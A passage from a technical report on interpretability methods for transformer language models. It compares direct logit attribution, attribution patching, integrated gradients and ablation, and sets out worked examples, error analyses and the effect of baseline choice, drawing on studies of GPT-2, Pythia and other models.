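With the baseline (1.5, 1), the replacement changes the first number by only 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, so AtP and ablation now give 0.5. Ordinary DLA stays at 1 because it uses no baseline from another prompt. The gap equals the baseline's DLA score, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

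If we add a later layer that reads $a$ and writes $-0.6a$, only 40% of the component's output reaches the readout. With the zero baseline, ablation gives 0.4, and so does AtP, because the gradient through the later layer is (0.4, −0.4). DLA still gives the component 1 and gives the later layer −0.6. These add up to the correct 0.4, but a researcher who looked only at the component's score would think its effect was 2.5 times as large as it is.

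| Later layer | Baseline | DLA | AtP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Erases 60% | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Erases 60% | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adds a second copy | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AtP and ablation agree in every row because everything in the example is linear. In a real model, their agreement is evidence that the metric changes at a steady rate between the baseline and the normal activation. It doesn't show which path the influence takes or whether the baseline was sensible.

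If the DLA score differs from the other two here, the baseline itself favours one of the answers, later layers alter what the component wrote, or both. Repeating the comparison with a zero baseline separates the two causes. In the last row both are present and cancel exactly, so three equal scores for one component don't quite prove that the conditions hold. If the three scores match for each of many components, the conditions probably hold, because otherwise the errors would have to cancel every time.

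### Many names for one number

The same problem came up earlier in research on scoring a network's inputs, such as pixels or words. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that different gradient methods produced surprisingly similar heat maps, and asked when the methods are equivalent. They compared five methods, including one that multiplies each input by its gradient (AtP with a zero baseline) and one that sets one input at a time to zero (zero ablation). They proved that all five give the same scores if the model is linear. Linear models are also the only ones in which the scores of every set of inputs add up to the effect of removing that set.

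Their experiments include a network that comes close to this case, a very shallow one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods agreed on it, and Ancona and colleagues concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. This is a real finding about the network, but it is only one, however many methods agree. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) adds Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a total among contributors, to the methods that coincide on linear models without a constant term, so agreement among these methods on such a model also amounts to a single measurement.

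Researchers also sometimes use one name for different calculations. For example, van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that turns numerical data into formulas, and ranked its components by what they call direct logit attribution. They restored components in order of rank and needed almost all of them before the model performed properly. But they computed the ranking by patching out one component at a time and measuring the change in the logit, which this report calls ablation. Their result is therefore evidence against ranking components by single ablations and has no bearing on DLA as defined above. Their scores would agree very closely with ablation scores simply because both are calculated the same way.

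### How nearly the conditions hold in GPT-2

In GPT-2 the last MLP layer and its neurons meet the first condition exactly, because only the final normalisation comes after them. Attention heads do not, because even those in the last layer have an MLP layer after them. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that DLA and ablation scores of whole layers correlated poorly in all but the late layers. The better agreement in late layers is roughly what the algebra predicts, because few later components remain to respond to an ablation.

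Freezing the normalisation can change a component's score considerably. Suppose a component contributes 1 to a logit difference of 3.5, and removing it makes the final vector 10% smaller. The model then divides the remaining 2.5 by a smaller number, which raises it to 2.78. The direct effect is therefore 3.5 − 2.78 = 0.72, whereas DLA gives 1.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they computed the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. The DLA scores were off by 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The team then replaced the divisor in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, and briefly retrained the model. The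 error was exactly zero in the resulting model and 58% in a control model retrained with its normalisation intact. These figures are for the logit of the correct next token. The error may be smaller for a logit difference, because a new divisor rescales all logits by the same factor and the difference between two logits is often smaller than the logits are.

Baroni and colleagues compared AtP with activation patching on 480 indirect-object prompts and found that removing normalisation left AtP's errors about the same. This surprised them because Nanda had described normalisation as an especially awkward nonlinearity for AtP. Most of AtP's error on those prompts must come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

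A frozen normalisation can still be good enough for some purposes. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) scored neurons in the second-to-last MLP layer of GPT-2 small by reading their outputs directly, then measured their direct effects by patching only the direct path. The results differed only in magnitude. Patching the top ten neurons together gave the same result as adding up their separate direct effects. This follows algebraically whenever the normalisation and the baseline have little influence, so the comparison is a fair check on both. But both methods leave out the last MLP layer, so neither would detect it if that layer erased what the neurons wrote.

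### A head whose output later heads erase

The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components free up room in it by removing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear instance of this erasure in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and eight attention heads per layer.

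To follow a component's output through the model, they used a projection ratio:

$$\text{PR}(r, a) = \frac{r \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Here $a$ is the component's output and $r$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the output is still fully present in the stream, and 0 means it is gone. On 300 random samples of training text, the ratio for one first-layer head, L0H2, rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2, and together they erased a median of 90.7% of its output.

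Most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading what L0H2 wrote, rather than on their outputs happening to point the other way. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the content that the six heads copy, and changed nothing else, the ratio after the third layer's heads stayed at 0.91.

They next applied DLA to both sides. For the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 samples of text, they compared L0H2's DLA score with the score of the part of the six heads' output that responds to L0H2. The two correlated at −0.70, and the slope of the fitted line was −0.61. On average, then, the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution, which is close to the invented 60% in the example above. (The 90.7% is higher because it measures erasure along L0H2's own output, and the 61% along the directions of particular tokens.)

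Finally, the team built four prompts on which DLA would be misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". DLA attributed a substantial share of the preference for "bottom" over "top" to L0H2. L0H2's score hardly changed when the researchers replaced its input with the input from unrelated text, and this held across 300 different texts. The other heads with the highest DLA scores on the four prompts lost much of their score under the same treatment.

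This last test depends on the baseline as well as on erasure. Subtracting the head's DLA score on an unrelated text from its score on the cupboard prompt gives its direct effect relative to that text, and this effect was close to zero. A head that always wrote the same vector, pointing towards "bottom", would produce this result even if nothing erased it. L0H2's score is therefore misleading both because the head writes much the same thing whatever the prompt and because later heads remove most of it.

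Comparing DLA with ablation works well here because ablation runs the layers that do the erasing. AtP would probably expose the error too, because its gradient passes back through the six heads, and each head's output is linear in the content it copies when its attention is fixed. Janiak and colleagues recommend using activation patching alongside DLA and testing prompts with different correct answers, but note that they studied one head in one model. McGrath and colleagues saw signs of similar erasure by late MLP layers. However, self-repair can also produce a low ablation score beside a high DLA score, so the comparison shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

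### Why integrated gradients must match ablation

Another pair of methods agrees for a reason unrelated to linearity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG) to avoid a known weakness of plain gradients. In the paper's example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method like AtP gives the input no credit, although returning the input to its baseline of 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. IG averages the gradient from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the input change of 2 to get 1, the correct change in output.

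For a function $F$ of several inputs, the IG score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property they call completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. If only one input differs between $x$ and $x'$, that input must get the whole change.

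Researchers can apply IG to a single component by moving only that component's output from the baseline to its normal value, while the rest of the model runs as usual. Let $g(t)$ be the metric when the component's output is $b + t(a_c - b)$. Then $g(1)$ is the metric on the normal run, $g(0)$ is the metric after ablation, and

$$s_{\text{abl}} = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(t)\, dt = (a_c - b)^{\top} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_c}\, dt = s_{\text{IG}}$$

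The last integral runs along the line from $b$ to $a_c$. The derivation's only assumption about the later layers is that the metric has a gradient almost everywhere along that line. Ancona and colleagues made the same observation when they rewrote the effect of setting one input to zero as that input times its average gradient between zero and its original value.

The equality depends on moving one component at a time. Suppose the metric is the smaller of two components, which have values of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Setting either component to 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each a score of 1. IG also gives each a score of 1 when applied to them separately. If both components move together from 0 to their values, the first is always smaller, so IG gives it a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Completeness then fixes only the sum of the IG scores, so comparing the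 individual scores with ablation is a real test.

In practice, IG uses a limited number of points along the line, and it matches ablation more closely as that number grows. Using only the point at the normal activation gives AtP. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies patching a model's whole state, reports that using only the halfway point already does better than AtP. On mirrored sets of prompts, AtP's error is to a first approximation twice the halfway version's error, with the opposite sign.

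### McCann's comparison

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested IG and AtP as predictors of mean ablation. The main test model was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets of three kinds. McCann trained five copies, compared the predicted and measured effects of 10 components in each, and required a correlation above 0.99. The metric was the loss, the model's average prediction error, so a component's measured effect is how much that error increases when the component's output is replaced with its mean.

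IG with 32 points correlated with the measured effects at 0.9995 or more in every copy. McCann calls this a tautological pass. Completeness makes the prediction and the measurement the same quantity. The result therefore shows that 32 points are enough and that the code works, but it cannot support any account of what the components do.

AtP's correlations in the five copies were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. With only 10 components, most of these are hard to tell from zero, so it is safer to say that AtP's predictions were unrelated to the measured effects than that they were the reverse of them. McCann repeated the comparison on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, with 1,024 tokens of text:

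| Layer | Measured rise in loss (nats) | AtP | IG, 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.04 | 0.15 | 5.87 |
| 1 | 6.02 | 0.03 | 5.97 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 0.12 | 5.27 |
| 4 | 5.56 | 0.06 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 0.37 | 5.36 |

The correlation with the measured effects was 0.05 for AtP and 0.98 for IG. Neither correlation is very informative, because there were only six layers and their effects all lay between 5.1 and 6.0 nats. The sizes of the predictions are more informative, since AtP's were at least 14 times too small. Replacing a single layer was also a drastic intervention that took the model most of the way to random guessing. The intact model's loss was 3.1 nats, and guessing at random among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

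McCann also made a comparison that could have failed. After aligning the copies of the bracket model as well as possible, McCann used the component effects in the first copy to predict those in the other four. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the 0.99 that the same procedure gave within a single copy.

### Why AtP fails on the training loss

McCann attributes AtP's failure to a fully trained model sitting near a minimum of the loss, where gradients are small and noisy. This explanation is incomplete because training makes the gradients with respect to the *weights* small, while AtP uses gradients with respect to *activations*.

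A short argument connects the two. A head or MLP layer produces its output $a$ by multiplying some internal vector by an output matrix. Scaling this matrix up by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ turns $a$ into $(1 + \varepsilon)a$ on every prompt, which changes the average loss $L$ by approximately

$$\varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[a^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right]$$

where the average runs over the training data. At a minimum, no small change to the weights alters the average loss to first order, so this expression must be zero. But the quantity in brackets is the AtP score for the loss with a zero baseline. Its average is therefore zero for every such component, however much damage removing the component would do.

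McCann used a mean baseline, which adds another term, the mean output times the average gradient. If the component adds a trained bias vector to its output, the average gradient is zero by the same argument, and this term vanishes. The bracket model has no biases, so the term may not vanish there. Real training also stops short of an exact minimum, and McCann measured the scores on a limited sample of text. The AtP scores should therefore be small remainders with no particular relation to the true effects. This fits the Pythia figures well and the erratic correlations in the bracket model reasonably well.

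None of this applies to logit differences on chosen prompts. Imagine a model that chooses between two words, and a component that alone decides the choice by writing a logit difference of 2.2 in favour of the first word on every prompt. Suppose the first word is right nine times in ten. A difference of 2.2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the average loss is at its minimum, 0.33 nats. Making the component slightly stronger would lower the loss on nine prompts in ten and raise it on the tenth by the same total amount, so AtP gives the component a score of zero, even though removing it raises the average loss to 0.69 nats. If the metric is the logit difference instead, its gradient is the same everywhere, and DLA, AtP and zero ablation all give 2.2.

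Training pushes the slope of the average loss toward zero, but not the slope of a logit difference. Even with the loss as the metric, if a researcher used only the prompts on which the first word is right, the gains and losses would no longer cancel, and AtP would give −0.22.

Results on trained models support this. In the Llama-3.1-70B comparison described earlier, AtP's scores were close to those of activation patching. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP did better than the other fast approximations to activation patching they tried, and Syed and colleagues found that it beat existing automated methods at recovering circuits for specific tasks. McCann's advice to use IG by default for checking patch effects in any converged model is therefore too broad. Using IG would also save no computation, because IG with 32 points needs 32 forward and backward passes per component, while the ablation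 whose result it reproduces needs one forward pass.

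## Where the linear approximation breaks

AtP is inaccurate when the slope of the metric changes between a component's normal activation and the baseline. Taylor's theorem, a standard result in calculus, gives the size of the error. Write $a$ for the component's normal output and $\delta = b - a$ for the change that the patch makes. Then

$$s_{\text{AtP}} - s_{\text{patch}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

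$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each number in the component's output. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how fast the slope for number $i$ changes as number $j$ rises. Multiplying the table by $\delta$ on both sides gives the rate at which the slope changes along the line from $a$ to $b$. The remainder $\Phi$ depends on how $H$ changes along that line.

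Halving a small patch cuts the second-order term to a quarter and the score to about half, so the relative error also halves. AtP should therefore be most accurate when the two prompts produce similar activations.

### A function that flattens out

Suppose a component's output is one number and the metric is $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Its slope is $e^{-a}$ and its second derivative is $-e^{-a}$. If the normal activation is 3 and the baseline is 0, patching lowers the metric by 0.950. The slope at 3 is 0.0498, so AtP predicts a drop of 3 × 0.0498 = 0.149. The second-order term, which estimates the error, is ½ × (−0.0498) × 9 = −0.224. Subtracting it raises the predicted drop to 0.373.

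| Normal activation | Baseline | Patching score | AtP | AtP with second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.149 | 0.373 |
| 0 | 3 | −0.950 | −3.000 | 1.500 |

In the first row, where the change is small, the correction removes most of the error. In the last row, the normal activation is on the steep part of the curve, so AtP overestimates the effect threefold. The correction then overshoots and gives the score the wrong sign.

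In 2023, Syed and colleagues found a curve like the one in the last row. They scored the connections in a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings, and a linear fit to the AtP scores accounted for 27% of the variance in the patching scores ($R^2 = 0.27$). When they moved one outlying connection gradually from its normal to its contrasting activation, the metric curved away from AtP's linear approximation, which overestimated the change.

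They also took the slope of the best-fit line, 0.531, as a sign that AtP makes effects look twice as large as they are. That inference is weak because an $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of only 0.52, and at that correlation, two sets of scores with almost the same spread would give a slope of about 0.53.

Their paper also identifies a metric for which AtP cannot work at all. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from those of the normal run. It is zero on the normal run and can only rise, so every gradient is zero. AtP then gives every component a score of zero, and the second-order term and the remainder make up the whole effect. (McCann's tiny AtP scores for the training loss have a similar cause.)

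### Saturated attention

An attention head sets how much it reads from each earlier position by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. The softmax function then turns these dot products into shares of attention that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its share follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1.

Suppose a head gives "Mary" 99.8% of its attention on the normal prompt, which is log-odds of 6. With the key from the contrasting prompt, the log-odds fall to −1 and the share to 26.9%. The share drops by 73 percentage points, but AtP predicts a drop of only 1.7 points because it extrapolates from the slope at the starting point, where the curve is nearly flat.

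Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in Pythia-12B, a public language model, using a pair of prompts asking which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. They scored each head's queries, keys, values and outputs separately. Many of the components that AtP wrongly ranked low were queries and keys that, when replaced, greatly changed where the head attended.

Their remedy, the QK fix, recalculates the attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

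$$s_{\text{QK}} = \big(\alpha(x) - \alpha_{\text{patched}}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial \alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the vector of attention weights for one query. A key's score is the sum over all the queries that attend to it. Scoring every query and key this way takes less compute than two forward passes. But the fix covers only the softmax directly after the patched query or key. If a researcher patches a head's output, attention in *later* heads may also be saturated, and the fix doesn't correct for that.

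### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

The second problem that Kramár and colleagues describe arises when a component pushes the metric one way directly and the other way through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If AtP gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, it estimates the total as 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The researcher may then drop the component from the list.

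Their solution, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting scores:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\,s_{\text{AtP}}^{(\ell)}\,\big|$$

The sum has $L$ terms, but the divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose a model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 22 passes gives 0.01. The result is 1.22/23, or 0.053, which is about half the true score but five times the plain AtP score. GradDrop discards the sign, so its output is useful for deciding which components to patch, but not as an estimate of the effect.

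The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is suggestive. Among the neurons that GradDrop rescued, the three most serious misses had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect to cancel, so any cancellation would have to be between indirect paths.

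Kramár and colleagues use the name AtP* for AtP with both changes. They found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem, and GradDrop then helps less.

### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues tested whether AtP ranks components well, but not whether its scores are the right size. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how large AtP's errors are in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used indirect-object prompts, simple factual prompts, and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. They made the contrasting prompts by swapping a name in the indirect-object prompts and replacing one word or word piece with a random one in the others. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct next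 token.

They also tested the second-order correction. It takes only one more backward pass than AtP, because software can compute $H\delta$ without building the whole table $H$. For large patches, they split the line from $a$ to $b$ into several steps and corrected each one, which should divide the remainder by about the square of the number of steps.

The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest patching scores, as a percentage of the range of those scores.

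| Task | Model | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | not reported |
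| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The one-step correction helped in every case except Pythia-410M on indirect objects, where it overshot, as in the last row of the invented example. Errors are much larger for the top five heads than for typical heads. In a separate test of all heads in four of the models, the median error was 4% to 7% before correction and about 1% after. AtP is least accurate for the heads researchers care about most, and a summary over all heads would not show this.

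On the factual prompts, the correction removed little of the error, and curvature probably doesn't explain the rest. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time. This method's estimate must approach the patching score as the number of points grows. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, its error was 40.6% with 10 points, almost the same as the five-step correction's. For Pythia-410M on indirect objects, its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. If an error doesn't shrink with more points, the most likely cause is a mismatch between the replacement the estimates assume and the one used to compute the reference scores.

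### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the main source of error is the network after the patched component, not the component itself. They patched the inputs of MLP neurons and compared the curvature of the metric, which depends on everything downstream, with the curvature of the neuron's activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting AtP with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, far larger than with no correction.

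For attention heads, the conclusion is hard to dispute, since a head's output goes through only linear steps before it reaches the later layers. For neurons, other measurements in the same paper are evidence against it. Replacing a neuron's input has exactly the same effect as replacing its output with the matching value, so the patching scores are equal. But AtP has to approximate the neuron's activation function only when the patch is at the input. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for patches at the input and 6.2% for patches at the output, so most of the input error came from the activation function.

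The local correction may have failed partly because Zhang and Wang's formula omits a factor. They write the correction as half the activation function's second derivative times the squared change in input. By the chain rule, this should also be multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, which differs from neuron to neuron.

### A warning score, and a head it catches

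To find unreliable estimates without running the patches, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the AtP score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\, \delta|}{2\,|s_{\text{AtP}}|}$$

A value of $\tilde{R}$ near 1 means the leading correction is about as large as the estimate and might reverse its sign. In the invented example, $\tilde{R}$ is 0.25 for the small change and 1.5 for the two large ones.

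In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a component whose estimate was off by more than 50% had a higher $\tilde{R}$ than a component with a smaller error 70% of the time, when chance would give 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. This implies that about 16% of all estimates were bad, and about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low $\tilde{R}$ is therefore fairly reassuring, but a high one is mainly a reason to run the patch.

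The score did much better on components with larger effects. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of their true effect, the 70% figure rose above 97% in each of the top three quarters, in every model tested. The weaker overall result is probably because relative errors are unstable when the true effect is close to zero. $\tilde{R}$ can still miss errors because it uses the curvature only at the normal activation. If the metric is straight there but bends sharply further along, the score is low even though the estimate is wrong.

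In GPT-2 small, the score flagged head 11 in layer 4, known as L4H11. On the indirect-object prompts, the head's patching score was 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. AtP gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its $\tilde{R}$ was 1.32, and the one-step correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. (Zhang and Wang describe it as a head that detects repeated tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues had listed it among the heads that attend to the previous token. Neither AtP nor patching could settle which description is right.)

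The usual measures of agreement would not have revealed this error. AtP's top 20 heads included 19 of patching's top 20, missing only L4H11, the 7th most important head. The rank correlation over all heads was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it.

### Errors that recur from prompt to prompt

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tried to learn AtP's errors from a few patches and use them to improve many estimates. In one experiment, they scored all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B on a single prompt, with a limit of 256 patches. They patched 64 neurons spread across the range of AtP scores, took the median error, and shifted the estimate for every unpatched neuron by that amount. They used the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest AtP scores. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used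 the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest scores.

This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases, at least three quarters of a layer's neurons shared one. The sample has to be representative, though. A shift calculated from only the highest-scoring neurons made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors that persist across prompts. They ran 1,600 patches on attention heads over 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and used it to correct that head's average AtP score on 100 new prompts. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% in one of them on indirect-object prompts. This was possibly because the team had patched heads mainly where their AtP scores were large, and the errors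 there may not have been typical.

Where AtP's errors can be learned in this way, they are not random noise, and this matters for averaging. Write the error for head $c$ on prompt $p$ as $\beta_c + \varepsilon_{pc}$, where $\beta_c$ is the part that recurs and $\varepsilon_{pc}$ varies around zero. The average error over $n$ prompts is

$$\beta_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \varepsilon_{pc}$$

Suppose $\beta_c$ is 0.05 and the varying part has a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging over 100 independent prompts shrinks the varying part to about 0.02 but leaves $\beta_c$ at 0.05. Past a certain point, adding prompts makes the AtP score more repeatable but no more accurate (in measurement theory, more reliable but no more valid), so two halves of the data could agree almost perfectly on a wrong score.

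Zhang and colleagues also measured how one-sided the errors were across heads after averaging over prompts. The net error was between 81% and 96% of the total error, so at least 90% of the total was in one direction. Most of the error may come from only a few heads. In an illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. But if AtP shifts all heads' scores by a similar amount, a correlation with patching won't show the shift, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

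Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, found that averaging over prompts did reduce cancellation. Both findings can be true, since a head can have some errors that depend on the prompt and others that recur across prompts. A researcher can tell which kind dominates by patching the same few heads on several prompts and comparing the errors.

### When the two scores differ in sign

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports the most extreme mismatch in these studies, in one of its two robot-control models. AtP tracked patching closely in GR00T N1.7, but their correlation in π0.5 was only 0.089.

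The study changed the robot's instructions in five ways, such as using synonyms or reversing directions like "left" and "right". It then restored one layer's normal activation during a run on the changed instruction. The metric was a loss, so restoring a useful layer should lower it. For reversed directions in π0.5, patching four of the layers lowered the loss by roughly 0.05 to 0.35, but AtP predicted a rise of 0.0002 to 0.0013.

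A sign error like this can occur when the metric first moves in one direction and then reverses on the way to the other activation. The study suggests a threshold or saturation effect but doesn't test for one. Reversed directions explain only part of the problem, because excluding them raised the correlation only to 0.097 and the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251. Replacing the output of a whole attention layer doesn't seem to be the full explanation either, since the patches did that in GR00T as well.

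### What AtP shares with DLA and not with ablation

AtP's gradient is a sum over all the paths from a component to the output, including the direct path. An AtP score therefore consists of a direct part, which is close to the component's DLA score minus the baseline's, and an estimate of the indirect part. Both methods treat the direct path as linear, but DLA holds the divisor in the final normalisation fixed, while AtP lets it change at its initial rate. Kramár and colleagues compared the two treatments for a toy model that only normalises. Holding the divisor fixed was generally more accurate when the patch turned the vector by more than 60 degrees, and often less accurate otherwise.

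Saturation can make AtP and DLA agree on a misleading result. Suppose an earlier component keeps attention high in the head from the earlier example, whose attention to "Mary" falls from 99.8% to 26.9%. Suppose also that the head adds 3 to the logit difference at full attention, and that the earlier component adds 0.2 directly. Ignoring normalisation, ablating the earlier component lowers the logit difference by 0.2 + 3 × 0.729 = 2.39. DLA estimates the effect as 0.2 because it leaves out the later head, and AtP estimates it as 0.2 + 3 × 0.017 = 0.25 because the gradient through the saturated head is almost zero. A researcher who compared only DLA and AtP would conclude that the component has a small effect, nearly all of it direct.

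Ablation gives the right total because it recomputes the softmax. Comparing it with attribution patching (AtP) therefore tests whether AtP's linear approximation holds, but tests little else. AtP fails this test for L4H11 and for π0.5.

Even a close match is evidence of linearity only over the distance the patch covers. On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found a median AtP error of 4.9% when they replaced activations with those from another prompt and 13.2% when they replaced them with zeros.

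## The shared choice of baseline

A head's output can be replaced with zeros or with its output on another prompt, and this choice affects both the size of AtP's error and what the score measures. The two replacements remove different things from the model, so a head can matter under one but not the other without either score being wrong. Agreement between methods that use the same baseline cannot test the choice of baseline.

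### What each baseline removes

A component's output on a prompt $x$ is the sum of its average over some set of prompts, $\mu$, and its deviation from that average on this prompt:

$$a_c(x) = \mu + d(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, and mean ablation removes only $d(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zero ablation because the mean baselines it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. A large drop in performance then shows only that the model needs the heads' complete output, including the part that never changes.

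Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt drawn at random from the same set, which replaces $d(x)$ with the other prompt's deviation. Using a contrasting prompt instead of a random one is a more careful version of the same approach, because it keeps most of $d(x)$.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using the constant that does the least damage:

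$$b^* = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(p(x),\ p(x \mid a_c \leftarrow b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction for the next token and $D$ measures how far the ablated prediction is from the normal one. There is no formula for $b^*$, so the method starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
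| Zero | The whole output | Nothing | Does the model need this component at all? |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the chosen prompts | The average over those prompts | Does the behaviour depend on what varies? |
| Resample | The same as the mean | Information about some other prompt | Does the behaviour survive wrong information from this component? |
| Contrasting prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Everything they share, plus the other prompt's version of the difference | Does the component carry this one difference? |
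| Optimal | Whatever varies across the chosen prompts | The least harmful constant | How well could the model do if this component knew nothing about the prompt? |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example in which the right answer is known, because researchers compiled the tiny transformer from a program instead of training it. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every string, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and changes nothing, while zero ablation destroys it.

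Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three automatic search methods based on resample ablation appeared to miss it. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation to define the true circuit as well, all three methods recovered that circuit perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

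A mean baseline has the same problem, because it depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over indirect-object prompts keeps the information that a name should come next, while an average over ordinary web text loses most of it. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise when a reader made this point in the comments on *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, their post summarising their paper.

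### Agreement from a shared difference

AtP and activation patching both use the difference $\delta = b - a$ between the baseline and the normal activation. Each score is the length of that difference multiplied by a rate:

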